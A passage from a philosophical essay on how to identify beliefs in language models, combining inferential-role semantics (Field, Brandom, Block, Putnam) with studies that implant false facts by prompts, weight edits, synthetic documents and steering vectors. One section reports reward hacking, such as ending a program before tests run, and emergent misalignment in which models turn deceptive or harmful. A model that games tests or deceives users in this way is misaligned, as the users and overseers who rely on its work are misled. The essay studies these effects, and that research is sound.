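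She can't state every relevant belief, however. Consider a case in which the prompt does not mention whether the snake is behind glass. Model A gives this a probability of 0.1, and model B gives it 0.6. Both think that a venomous rattling snake has a 0.95 chance of being dangerous if there is no glass and a 0.05 chance if there is. Told only that the snake is venomous, model A should answer

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86,

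and model B should answer

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41.

A researcher who had not thought of the glass might conclude that the models mean different things by "dangerous". She could add a sentence about the glass, but the models might also differ over whether the snake is sedated or whether the rattle is a recording. Each addition rules out one explanation and leaves others. The number of possible backgrounds doubles with each belief that could be true or false, so ten such beliefs give 1,024.

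Brandom uses the differences between people's background beliefs to explain communication. On his account, a listener can understand a remark without sharing the speaker's idea of it, but she needs to work out what follows from it given the speaker's other beliefs and what follows given her own. A researcher could test whether a model can do this by telling model A that a colleague gives only a 20% chance that rattling snakes are venomous but otherwise agrees with model A, then asking what probability the colleague would give to the snake being dangerous. The right answer is 0.27, which is model B's own figure. Success would suggest that model A can allow for the difference in background, although it might show only that the model is good at arithmetic.

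A more basic difficulty is that the stated background has to mean the same thing to both models. Suppose model B uses "venomous" to mean "poisonous to eat". If told that rattling snakes are venomous, it will advise against cooking one but may still treat picking one up as safe. The researcher could define "venomous" in the prompt, but the models might also understand the words in the definition differently. Stating the background can therefore extend agreement in meaning to new words only if the models already agree on the meanings of others.

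### Comparing profiles for similarity

One could avoid this regress by comparing two thinkers without first assuming that any of their words have the same content. The philosopher Paul Churchland suggested a way to do this with neural networks. The activity of a network's layer is a list of numbers, one for each unit, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. Churchland proposed that nearby points have similar meanings. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, credit the proposal with explaining, among other things, why people recognise a word faster when they have just seen a related one.

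Laakso and Cottrell also quote Fodor and Lepore's 1992 reply that two concepts can have similar positions only if they are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meaning. If one thinker's space has a dimension for length and another's has a dimension for danger, the same coordinates could stand for a long snake in the first and a dangerous one in the second. To match the dimensions, we would have to know which ones mean the same thing, and that was the original problem.

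Laakso and Cottrell answer that we can compare the distances between points instead of their positions. They give both networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of resulting points in each network, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of distances. For example, suppose the distances between the points for a snake, a lizard and a bicycle are 2, 4 and 5 in one network and 4, 8 and 10 in the other. The correlation is 1, because each distance in the second network is twice the corresponding distance in the first. The method works even if the networks have different numbers of units, and it doesn't require knowing what any unit stands for.

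Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks trained to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the light measurements in four numerical codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species, and trained five networks on each code from different random starting points. Correlations between networks trained on the same code were above 0.87. Between networks trained on different codes, correlations were above 0.8 for three of the codes and somewhat lower with the fourth, which just numbered the samples in order. They also found similar arrangements in networks with different numbers of internal units.

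These figures overstate how independently the networks arrived at the same arrangement. Before training, two of the codes already had a correlation of almost 1 with each other, and a third had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. All the networks also learned the same five colour names, and any network that learns to separate reds from blues is likely to place the reds near one another. But the experiment still answers the objection about dimensions, because the calculation doesn't use what the dimensions mean.

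The same calculation could compare inferential profiles. A researcher would choose, say, fifty sentences and record the probability a model gives each one under many different suppositions. Each sentence's list of probabilities gives it a position, and fifty sentences have 1,225 distances between them. Distances are useful here because they can be similar in two models that give the sentences very different probabilities. Without any supposition, model A gives a probability of 0.9 to "Rattling snakes are venomous" and 0.865 to "This rattling snake is dangerous", while model B gives 0.2 and 0.27, so the two sentences are close together in both models.

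This comparison matches the two models' sentences by spelling, and Fodor would object that sentences spelled the same can differ in meaning. Brandom replies that an interpreter can still start from shared words, map one speaker's sounds onto another's, and check how much of the pattern of inference is preserved. Two speakers may also share some responses to the world. Brandom says that he and the physicist Ernest Rutherford, for example, would both apply "electron" to a bolt of lightning. A model that handles only text lacks such responses, but shared spelling can still serve as a first guess at shared meaning, which the comparison may overturn. For example, the German "Gift", which means "poison", should be close to words for arsenic, and the English "gift" should not.

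More recent work suggests that even this first guess may be unnecessary. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues reported a method for translating between the vectors of different text-embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The method uses no matched pairs. This is close to what Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted for databases with renamed terms, and it answers the objection about dimensions more fully than the colour networks do. However, it doesn't show that the models have the same beliefs. Two embedding models could both place "Rattling snakes are dangerous" near "Rattling snakes are harmless" because the sentences are about the same subject.

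Fodor and Lepore also argue that similar meanings can't replace identical ones, even if we could measure similarity perfectly. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if he is only comatose. Things are always similar in particular respects, and it can matter a great deal which ones. A landscape with a tiger may look very similar to one without, and much of the purpose of cognition is to tell them apart.

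An overall similarity score for two profiles can also hide an important difference. Two models may agree on 99 out of 100 inferences and differ only over whether a rattling snake is dangerous, but that difference matters to a walker who asks them for advice. A researcher could give that inference more weight, but she would then need a reason to treat some inferences as more important to the belief than others, which brings back the problem of finding a privileged set.

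Similarity also can't be the test for whether two beliefs are the same. If belief x is the same as belief y, and y is the same as z, then x is the same as z, but x can be similar to y, and y to z, without x being similar to z. For example, if researchers retrain a model a hundred times, each version may be very similar to the one before, although the last has little in common with the first. Whatever the cut-off for "similar enough", neighbouring versions could therefore count as sharing a belief while the first and last do not.

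### Comparing sentences within one model

Field's account avoids comparing different thinkers. On his test, sentences p and q have the same role for a thinker if

P(p | r) = P(q | r) for every sentence r.

A model might assign "This snake is venomous" and "This snake is dangerous" the same probability given "This is a rattlesnake", but probabilities of 0.02 and 0.7 given "This is a large python". That one difference is enough to show that the sentences have different roles for this model.

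The test gives a stable result even when the thinker's other beliefs change. Suppose the thinker learns e and updates by conditionalisation, so that the new probability of each sentence is its old probability given e. Then, as long as "r and e" had a probability above zero,

P_new(p | r) = P(p and r | e) / P(r | e) = P(p | r and e).

The same calculation gives P_new(q | r) = P(q | r and e). Since "r and e" is itself a sentence, and p and q had the same role before the update, p and q were equally probable given "r and e". After the update, they are therefore equally probable given r. Learning e may greatly change the probabilities of p and q, but it cannot give them different roles.

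Training raised model B's probability for "Rattling snakes are venomous" only to 0.9, so the model did not become certain of the sentence. The result still holds if the model updates by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule, which changes the probabilities of e and not-e but keeps all probabilities conditional on either one the same. Since p and q match given e and given not-e before the update, they also match after it.

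Two sentences can have the same inferential role after an update even if their roles differed before it. A model that does not know which snake belongs to the head keeper treats "The keeper's snake is venomous" and "The snake in tank four is venomous" differently. Once it learns for certain that the keeper's snake is the one in tank four, it can use the two sentences interchangeably. A researcher who runs the test late in a conversation may therefore find a match that the conversation created.

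The test can also count different beliefs as the same. If a thinker is certain that p and q are either both true or both false, the thinker will give them equal probabilities conditional on any r with a probability above zero. "This animal has a heart" and "This animal has kidneys" would therefore have the same role for a biologist who is certain that an animal has a heart if and only if it has kidneys. To separate them, we need probabilities conditional on a sentence the biologist is certain is false, such as "This animal has a heart but no kidneys". We can define such probabilities by treating conditional probability as basic instead of calculating it as a ratio. A researcher can also ask a model to suppose that such a sentence is true, although the model may take this as a request for fiction.

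The test is also too strict, because measured probabilities are rarely equal. If a model would answer yes half the time, the rate measured from a hundred independent samples will typically be off by about five percentage points. The researcher therefore has to treat small differences as matches, and a chain of such matches can connect sentences with quite different roles.

Block notes that Field's account defines when two sentences have the same meaning for one person, but not what that meaning is or whether another person shares it. It therefore can't be used to compare what two models mean by "dangerous". Two sentences are also only sure to keep the same meaning as beliefs change if the beliefs are updated by conditionalisation or a similar rule, and experiments have found that models do not consistently update as Bayes' theorem requires. Training might change a model's response to "This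 snake is venomous" but not to "This snake has venom", so researchers should repeat the test after training. The test is still useful for choosing paraphrases, since it shows whether a given model treats "The shop opens on Sunday" and "The shop is open on Sundays" as the same claim.

### Recognising a belief and explaining its content

Stating the background and comparing the relations between sentences gives a researcher most of what she needs to identify a belief in practice. She will rely on her own understanding of the words, which is acceptable if she only wants to recognise which belief a model has. If model B's answers stay at 0.95 and 0.10 under the two stated backgrounds after training, and "dangerous" relates to other words much as it did before, she can reasonably treat "This rattling snake is dangerous" as the same claim. Field's test can help her choose the wordings.

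Explaining what makes a state the belief it is requires more, because the explanation can't rely on an interpreter who already knows what the words mean. A principled set of privileged inferences would provide such an explanation. Sellars's proposal is the best candidate, but it allows models A and B to disagree about the snake only if the real laws of nature help to fix content. Brandom counts all the inferences and gives up the idea that each sentence has its own content. He relies on shared norms and reference to explain how people with different beliefs can understand one another.

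Block suggests combining inferential role with reference. On this theory, content has an internal part, which is holistic, and an external part, which concerns what a thought is about and what would make it true. Suppose someone says "Toads cause warts" and later denies it. The internal part has changed but the external part has not, so the person has changed their mind about a single claim. The internal part still helps to explain behaviour. Block presents this as a promising theory that nobody has fully worked out.

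Fodor and Lepore object that nothing in the theory keeps the two parts of meaning together. They ask why a sentence could not have the inferential role of "Water is wet" but be true if and only if 4 is a prime number. Block replies that anyone who accepts that sentences have both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question, whatever their theory of meaning. If his theory is right, an inferential profile could at best capture the internal part of model B's belief. Whether that belief is about snakes would also depend on how the model is connected to snakes.

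## What happens in practice when one belief is changed

The argument for holism concerned what must happen to a model's other beliefs when it gives one up. Researchers have since changed beliefs in real models and checked which answers on other subjects also changed. Their results bear less on the philosophical argument than on whether, in practice, a model has an inferential profile to describe. If a change spreads along the model's own inferences, the profile can describe an orderly pattern. If the change stops at the trained sentence or reaches unrelated claims, there may be no single profile to find.

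### Four ways to change a belief

Suppose researchers want a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The easiest way is to say so in the prompt. This gives one instance of the model new information without changing the model's weights.

A second way is to edit the weights directly. Researchers write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, then change the weights so that the model gives a new object for the same subject and relation. AlphaEdit, a recent method, treats part of the network as a store of keys and values. The key is the model's internal representation of the subject, and the edit changes the value paired with it.

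Synthetic document fine-tuning takes longer. Another model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and blog posts that treat 450°F as the correct temperature, and the researchers train the target model on them as if they were ordinary text.

Finally, researchers can add a steering vector to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They calculate the vector by recording activations under two conditions and taking the average difference. Adding it to the activations in a new case changes neither the text nor the model's weights.

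Any of these might get the model to answer "450°F" to a question about cakes, so most of the work is checking everything else.

### How far a change ought to spread

Early studies sorted the other claims by hand. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, whose 2021 tests supplied the viper example, separated claims that should change with an update from neutral claims that should not. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues published RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits with questions about their consequences. For example, a model that learns the name of a man's son should also be able to name that son's sister. The editing methods of the time usually changed the target fact but often not the facts that depended on it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than these methods.

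Scores like these depend on somebody knowing the right consequences. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve reasons to doubt that anyone does. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it isn't clear whether it should conclude that Obama is Canadian, that Trudeau is American, or that both are from a third country. If it learns that an animal is a vertebrate, it should change its probability that the animal is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. And nobody can list what would follow from a claim like "the moon is made of cheese".

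Background beliefs are the problem most relevant to profiles. Two thinkers can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same news if they started with different background beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that accounted for a model's own background beliefs when scoring its behaviour after an edit. They avoided the difficulty by training a small language model from scratch on sentences generated from a database and fitting a Bayesian model to the same data. They could then use the Bayesian model to calculate exactly how each probability should change. After edits, the language model's probabilities consistently diverged from those values.

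Nobody can fit such a reference to a commercial model's training data, but the conditional part of an inferential profile offers a rough substitute. In the earlier example, training raised model B's probability that rattling snakes are venomous from 0.2 to 0.9. Model B gave "This rattling snake is dangerous" a probability of 0.95 if they are venomous and 0.10 if they are not. By its own lights, the probability of danger should therefore rise by

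(0.9 − 0.2) × (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.595,

from 0.27 to 0.865. If it rose only to 0.50, the change would have spread about 39% as far as the model's own inferences require. For a claim about the tides, the expected rise is zero, and any movement counts as excess.

This yardstick works only if the training changes the model's beliefs about danger solely by changing its beliefs about venom. A reptile book that describes a hiker dying from a bite doesn't meet that condition, because it teaches the model about the danger directly. The yardstick also fails for the claim that the moon is made of cheese, because a model asked to suppose this will probably just write a story.

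### Implanting twenty-four false facts

The most thorough comparison of methods is *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025). They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using prompts, AlphaEdit or synthetic documents. Some facts concerned events after the model's training data ended, so it had no reason to doubt them. Others were false versions of earlier events, plausible technical falsehoods (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane), or claims that plainly contradict basic knowledge (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

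For the prompts, they had Claude write twenty persuasive versions and kept the one that worked best. For the documents, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic texts (about 20 million tokens) mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

Three tests measured whether a model used the implanted fact when it wasn't asked about it directly. In the cake example, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompts and synthetic documents both did well on these tests, except with the most blatant falsehoods. AlphaEdit did badly, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the others, and giving it more rewordings of each claim did not reliably help. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at some disadvantage, because it was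 designed for one-sentence facts and the researchers had to break a story of several paragraphs into fragments.

The methods differed more when the implanted fact was challenged. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that agreed with the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Models given the fact only in a prompt often gave it up. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the other model. With six facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, none of four ways of lengthening its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, consistently weakened the belief.

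The researchers also used probes, small classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations. For most facts implanted by prompt or by documents, a standard probe classed the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false. The researchers then made the test harder by training the probe on other implanted facts. This probe identified most of the false ones, but it missed all the facts about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting an implanted fact this way need not mean that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents contain unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

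How well the model adopted a fact depended largely on how plausible the fact was beforehand. The probability that the untrained model assigned to the false option in a multiple-choice question predicted most of the later scores fairly well, with an r² of around 0.6. A thinker who revises beliefs sensibly should show a similar pattern, since strong prior beliefs ought to be harder to change.

Some of what looks like inference in the results on distant consequences may be recall. Each set of documents was based on a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true, including supporting evidence and possible implications. Slocum and colleagues supplied this detail deliberately, because the claim about gravity alone does not determine whether the year would change length. If a model's answer mentions that bakery ovens wear out early, the model may have inferred this from the temperature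 or learned it from a synthetic trade magazine. To tell which, one could delete every document that mentions oven maintenance, retrain the model, and repeat the question about the budget.

### Spread that is too narrow or too wide

Other results are more mixed. In early trials for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), training on some 4,600 documents reliably produced the intended belief in answers to direct questions, but the belief often failed to appear in tasks where it should have mattered. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to compare two sizes of model and reports a trade-off. The model with 3 billion parameters shifted related beliefs in the expected direction but also shifted control beliefs that should not have changed. The model with 8 billion kept the control beliefs steadier but did not always shift the related ones. Two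 models are too few to show that size caused the difference, but a test of related claims alone would have favoured the smaller model and missed its unwanted changes to the control beliefs.

Even a model that has been successfully implanted with a false fact can bring it up where it is barely relevant. Slocum and colleagues, for example, implanted a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Before they mixed web pages into the training data and took other precautions, models trained this way tended to mention their implanted fact in loosely related contexts, such as advice about a career in health policy. Unprompted use of a claim normally counts as evidence of belief, but a model may mention a drug unprompted just because it was recently trained on 40,000 documents about it. It is better evidence if the model uses the claim where it should affect the answer,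 such as when asked which ALS treatments a patient can get.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports wider damage. The researchers asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Half were real, and the rest were either famous fictions, such as Hogwarts, or names invented for the test, such as the Ondari River. The score is the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the others, so a perfect score is 1. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, even though a false claim about cakes, for example, implies nothing about the Ondari River. Training on thousands of confident documents about things that never happened probably makes a model more likely to accept unfamiliar names in general. That is a change in how the model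 forms beliefs, so a list of the false claim's consequences would not include it.

Quine's web of belief, a form of holism about evidence, suggests another check. On this picture, a thinker who meets an observation that conflicts with a general fact usually keeps believing the fact and blames something at the edge of the web, such as a faulty measurement. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested this on 1,709 items with models that are now old, including GPT-4. One item begins with a report that the kidney is not in the abdomen. In one task, the model chose the better of two explanations, either that the kidney really isn't there or that something such as a mistaken identification accounts for the report. In another, it chose whether to revise the statement that the kidney is in the abdomen or the statement that there was no mistaken identification.

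Choosing an explanation and choosing what to revise are nearly the same choice, but GPT-4 protected the general fact in 79.5% of items when explaining and only 15.6% when revising. If every answer was one of the two options, it protected the fact when explaining but gave it up when revising on at least 63.9% of the items. The awkward wording of the revision task may explain part of the gap, since revising a statement that there was *no* mistake involves an extra negation. Kim and Thorne also gave samples of each task to five people. When revising, these participants protected general facts more often than GPT-4 did, though two of the five protected them in no more than half the items. For GPT-4, at least, the two tasks support different answers about whether anatomy lay near the centre of its web of beliefs.

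### The same answer with different weight

The tests so far mostly measure what a model says once a belief is in place. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how much evidence it would then take to change what the model says. They distinguish a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction counts for. Their "content" is narrower than what philosophers mean by the content of a belief, so "current answer" is a safer name here.

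They used a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who starts with no opinion about the bias and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

One observer has seen one head in two tosses, and another has seen twenty heads in forty. Both put the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.5. They then see sixteen more tosses, twelve of them heads. The first observer's estimate rises to 14/20, or 0.70, and the second's to 33/58, or about 0.57. Before those sixteen tosses, a question about the next toss could not have told the two observers apart.

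To measure weight, Li and colleagues gave models many starting beliefs and followed each with the same m new tosses. They then estimated how strongly the model's new answer depended on the proportion of heads behind the old belief, a, and on the proportion among the new tosses, S. The weight is

w = m × a / S.

For an ideal observer, w equals the number of earlier tosses. After 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. A model with a = 0.5 and S = 0.4 would give its old belief the weight of only 20 tosses.

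Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 coin tosses written out one by one carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses. A summary of the same tosses, giving only the number of heads and tails, carried the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question also mattered. When a prompt told one model the coin's bias, no new evidence changed its answer to a question about the next hundred tosses, but when the question was about the next toss, the same statement carried the weight of 54 observations.

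Steering vectors gave the clearest case of a changed answer that held up poorly against new evidence. The researchers took the difference in activations between runs with 75% and 25% heads and added it once, at the end of a written record of tosses. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, this shifted the prediction as much as a real difference in the record would have. After sixteen new tosses, however, at most 12% of the shift remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen3, compared with 42% and 43% for the real records. A neutral passage of the same length about a town library left the shift in place, so the evidence in the new tosses must have removed it. In the larger Qwen3.8 27B, by contrast, 40% of the shift remained when the researchers added the vector at sixteen positions, more than the 29% that remained from a real record. Steered beliefs may therefore differ between models in how well they withstand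 new evidence, and the current answer does not show this difference.

Li and colleagues think that these models keep no running count of their evidence and recover a belief's weight by rereading the text each time. Their results with reasoning support this. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts and added the new ones, and 64 tosses counted as between 58 and 67 in either form. The study covers only coin tosses and did not test fine-tuning or editing the models' weights.

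Something similar seems to happen with ordinary facts. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts. They put a tag stating the relevant fact before each document, so that the model would learn to believe any fact placed in the tag. With ten thousand training facts, Qwen3 8B answered simple questions as though it believed an unfamiliar tagged fact 86% of the time without citing the tag, up from 9% before training. On questions about the fact's distant consequences, it came close to models trained on documents about that one fact. But when a user twice insisted that reliable sources said otherwise, it abandoned the fact more often than those models did. Insistence is partly social pressure and only partly evidence, so the comparison with coin tosses is loose.

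A profile taken at one moment can miss how firmly a model holds a belief. Smolin and Wilder's sixteen questions about a patient might show that the model's degree of belief in kidney disease is 0.3. The answers could be the same whether a single negative blood test would lower that to 0.05 or only to 0.25. In principle, Field's version of inferential role includes this difference, since it covers the probability of the disease given every possible test result. The profile misses it because a researcher has time to ask only a few questions, and she could fix this by giving the model some new evidence and asking again.

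An experimenter would need to give the model the evidence itself, not just ask it to suppose the evidence, because the form of the evidence affects the answer. In two of the larger models, stating sixteen tosses as a count shifted the answer about twice as far as writing out the same tosses.

### When later training ignores a belief

Training can also reveal differences that new evidence in the prompt does not. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied a side effect of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. For example, a model writing code might end the program before the tests run so that none can fail. Models trained to do this sometimes become deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations.

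Earlier researchers had found that if a prompt says during training that reward hacks are acceptable, the model still learns to hack but the wider harm mostly fails to appear. Jose and Stastny tested whether implanting a belief beforehand would have the same effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues indicated that the implant worked. The model described reward hacking positively, applied that view in related tasks, defended it in debate, and judged its own hacks more favourably.

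The researchers then trained the model to hack. Four runs of the model with the implanted belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale that averages ten measures of misbehaviour, while five runs of a model trained without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The implanted belief had, if anything, increased misbehaviour, whereas the prompt worked as before. In another experiment, the researchers wrote documents linking reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, a connection the model did not already make. Training the model to hack then made it more consequentialist. They conclude that document training can add an association but does not easily override one from the model's original training.

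The model may still have believed that reward hacking was acceptable, because the documents and the prompt made different claims. The documents concerned reward hacking in general and its uses to developers, while the prompt called it aligned behaviour "in this case". Similarly, a person can believe that bluffing is a respectable part of poker and still come to think of himself as a liar after months of bluffing for money. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better. Whether or not the model held the belief, a researcher who had relied on the profile to predict the effect of further training would have been badly wrong.

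The wider harm is an instance of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour. In the original 2025 case, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. One could describe this as a change of belief that spread. A model that comes to think it is fine to leave users exposed to hackers might infer that it is fine to harm them in other ways.

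The remedy, an extra sentence in the prompt, makes that description less likely. With or without the sentence, the model produces the same hacks and earns the same rewards, so it learns much the same thing about what works. The sentence changes what the hacks suggest about the kind of assistant that would write them. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a stranger example that supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the goals of the murderous one. Nothing in the benevolent goals implies malice, and the model connected the two through the character. Other researchers have found internal features corresponding to misaligned personas that help to control emergent misalignment. However, one replication on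 other models found no measurable benefit from the remedy.

A profile could help separate the two explanations. If training on insecure code changed the model's beliefs about code, the model should now judge the flawed programs safe when asked to review them. If the training changed the character that the model adopts, the model should still be able to find the flaws and should still infer that an attacker could exploit them, but it should no longer warn anyone. A deceptive character might lie in the review as well. One way to address this is to set a task where finding the flaw serves the character's own ends, such as choosing which of two programs would be easier to break into.

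### Whether the contents changed

None of these experiments shows that changing one belief changed the content of the others. We would expect a model that has a new opinion about cakes, but still means the same thing by "oven", to give new answers about bakery safety and maintenance. The number of changed answers therefore can't show whether the content of its other beliefs changed.

The pattern of changes across the model's answers is more informative. Suppose the training had taught the model to use "450°F" for the temperature that everyone else calls 350°F. It would then give the same new answer about cakes, but it should also misstate the temperature at which water boils and convert 450°F to about 177°C instead of 232°C. If its other temperatures and its conversions stay correct, the researcher has good reason to say that the model's belief about cakes changed and the meaning of "450°F"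 did not. This conclusion holds some inferences fixed, and a committed holist would ask what justifies her choice of those inferences.

A different problem arises when the change spreads too little. When Slocum and colleagues implanted the inverse cube law, the model used it to solve physics problems but could pick it out as false when asked to criticise a text. A researcher testing which law of gravity the model believed would get one profile from the problems and another from the criticism. Choosing a privileged set of inferences would not help, because the model makes an inference in one setting and rejects the same inference in the other. She could report the two profiles separately and say where each applies, but averaging them would describe a belief the model holds in neither setting.

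## Whether behaviour settles what a belief is about

One problem with holism is that it might imply that two models have different beliefs whenever their profiles differ. The opposite problem arises if two different beliefs can have the same profile, because a researcher could then record every inference a model makes and still not know what the model's belief is about.

### Cats and dogs

Block's matching definitions of cats and dogs are a small example of the problem. If we swap "cat" with "dog" and "kitten" with "puppy" throughout, we get the same sentences in a different order.

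A profile containing only such definitions is symmetrical, but a larger one need not be. If the model infers "It can climb trees" from "It is a cat" but not from "It is a dog", swapping "cat" and "dog" turns an inference the model makes into one it does not make. Language is so irregular that a profile with thousands of inferences is unlikely to have such a symmetry.

Block says that a theorist who finds definitions too few could count all the inferences or extend inferential roles outside the head into the world. Counting all the inferences brings back holism. It also doesn't settle which role belongs to cats, because a broken symmetry shows only that "cat" and "dog" have different roles.

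### Moving every word at once

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous an argument that no number of inferences can supply what is missing. An interpretation of a language gives each name an object, and gives each predicate, such as "cat" or "barks", the set of objects it applies to. Let π be a permutation of all the objects there are, which sends each object to exactly one object and never sends two to the same one. We can build a new interpretation by applying π to everything in the old one. A name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and a predicate that applied to the set S now applies to π(S), the set of objects to which π sends the members of S. Then

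π(x) ∈ π(S) if and only if x ∈ S,

so every simple sentence is true on the new interpretation exactly when it was true on the old one.

In a world that contains only Tom the cat, Rex the dog and Polly the parrot, a permutation π could send Tom to Rex, Rex to Polly and Polly to Tom. If we use π to reinterpret the words, "Tom" refers to the dog, and "cat" applies only to the dog. "Tom is a cat" is therefore still true. "Rex is a cat" is still false, because "Rex" now refers to the parrot. Sentences containing "not", "and" or "every" get their truth values from simpler ones, so their truth values do not change either. Any inference that preserved truth still does. Adding more inferences to the profile cannot exclude the new interpretation, because it fits all of them.

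How much this matters depends on what we want to know about a belief. Fodor and Lepore give a case in which "John" refers to Mary, "Mary" refers to John, and "loves" expresses the relation of being loved by someone. "John loves Mary" then means that Mary is loved by John, which is what it meant before. If a belief's content is just the set of circumstances in which it would be true, the permutation changes what the parts of the belief are about but not its content. This is not a problem for a researcher who wants to know whether a model believes that a bridge is closed, since the belief is true on either interpretation exactly when the bridge is closed. But she could not say that the belief is about the bridge rather than some other object.

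### Twin Earth

Another of Putnam's arguments suggests that inferential behaviour doesn't settle truth conditions either. In 1975 he imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on both would have made the same inferences about what they called "water", such as that it quenches thirst, falls as rain and puts out fires. Putnam held that the word nonetheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. So a traveller from Earth who pointed at a glass of XYZ and said "That's water" would be wrong, although a local who said the same would be right.

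With language models the match could be perfect. Suppose engineers on each planet train a model on letter-for-letter identical texts, starting from the same random numbers and taking every step in the same order. The two models would end up with the same weights and give the same answers to every prompt. If Putnam is right and the models have beliefs about water at all, their beliefs are about different liquids.

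Something similar could happen without the other planet. Two towns each have a Mill Lane bridge, and both councils publish a notice that reads "Mill Lane bridge is closed until Friday". Two instances of one model each read a different town's notice, then plan the same routes and give the same answers. If the second council published its notice by mistake, one instance has a true belief and the other a false one. To find out which bridge an instance's belief is about, a researcher would need to check where its notice came from, because prompting the instance again would not settle it.

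One could resist Putnam's verdict by saying that both instances believe only that the Mill Lane bridge in the town they have read about is closed. This describes something the instances share, much like the internal part of content in Block's theory, and explains why they plan the same routes, though it does not make both beliefs true. The profile can therefore individuate beliefs for predicting behaviour, but checking them against the facts also requires knowing the model's surroundings.

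### Adding sight and action

One reply is to include more than sentences in the inferential role. Simonelli (2023), in *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, distinguishes hyper-inferentialist theories, which admit only rules that relate sentences to other sentences, from strong inferentialist theories, which also admit rules that lead from perceptual states to sentences and from sentences to intentional actions. Philosophers usually classify Brandom's theory as strong, which fits his requirement that a speaker respond reliably to red things as well as reason with "red".

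A model that works only with text can at most meet the first standard. Many current models also accept photographs and can operate software, which brings them closer to the second. If such a model says "cat" when it sees photographs of cats, that breaks the symmetry between cats and dogs, even if all its inferences from sentence to sentence match. It also counts against most permutations, because an interpretation on which "cat" applies to parrots would leave unexplained why cats prompt the word.

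The reply to the permutation argument relies on what causes the model to use the word "cat". A defender of the argument may answer that we could permute the word "prompt" as well, but reinterpreting our description of the cause does not change the cause.

Twin Earth is harder, since XYZ looks and pours just like water. A theorist can extend the role to include the liquid itself, as in Block's second option, and then the two roles differ. But this difference does not show up in anything either model does, so it is not part of a behavioural profile.

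The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who named the "vector grounding problem" in 2023, argue that a text-only model can have internal states about the world if training has given those states a suitable function. For example, if people reward a model for true answers, an internal state may survive training because it tracks a fact about cats. On this view, too, reference depends partly on how the model acquired the state, while a profile covers only what the state does now.

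### Borrowed reference

Another possibility is that a model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) discuss several versions of this idea in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* and reject them all. In an example they adapt from Mandelkern and Linzen, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. This is her only belief about him, and it is false, because Gödel proved the result. Yet when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she is talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can acquire names in the same way, because the text it learns from has a history of meaningful use.

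Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote whatever object is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Lederman and Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier. A copy of *Silent Spring* means what Rachel Carson's text means, even though the copier intends nothing, and a model may preserve the intelligibility of its training text in a similar way. Steffen Koch traces the names a model uses back through chains of communication. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that these names belong to such chains but still allows the model's outputs to have meaning, truth-value and a derivative kind of reference that depends on design intentions.

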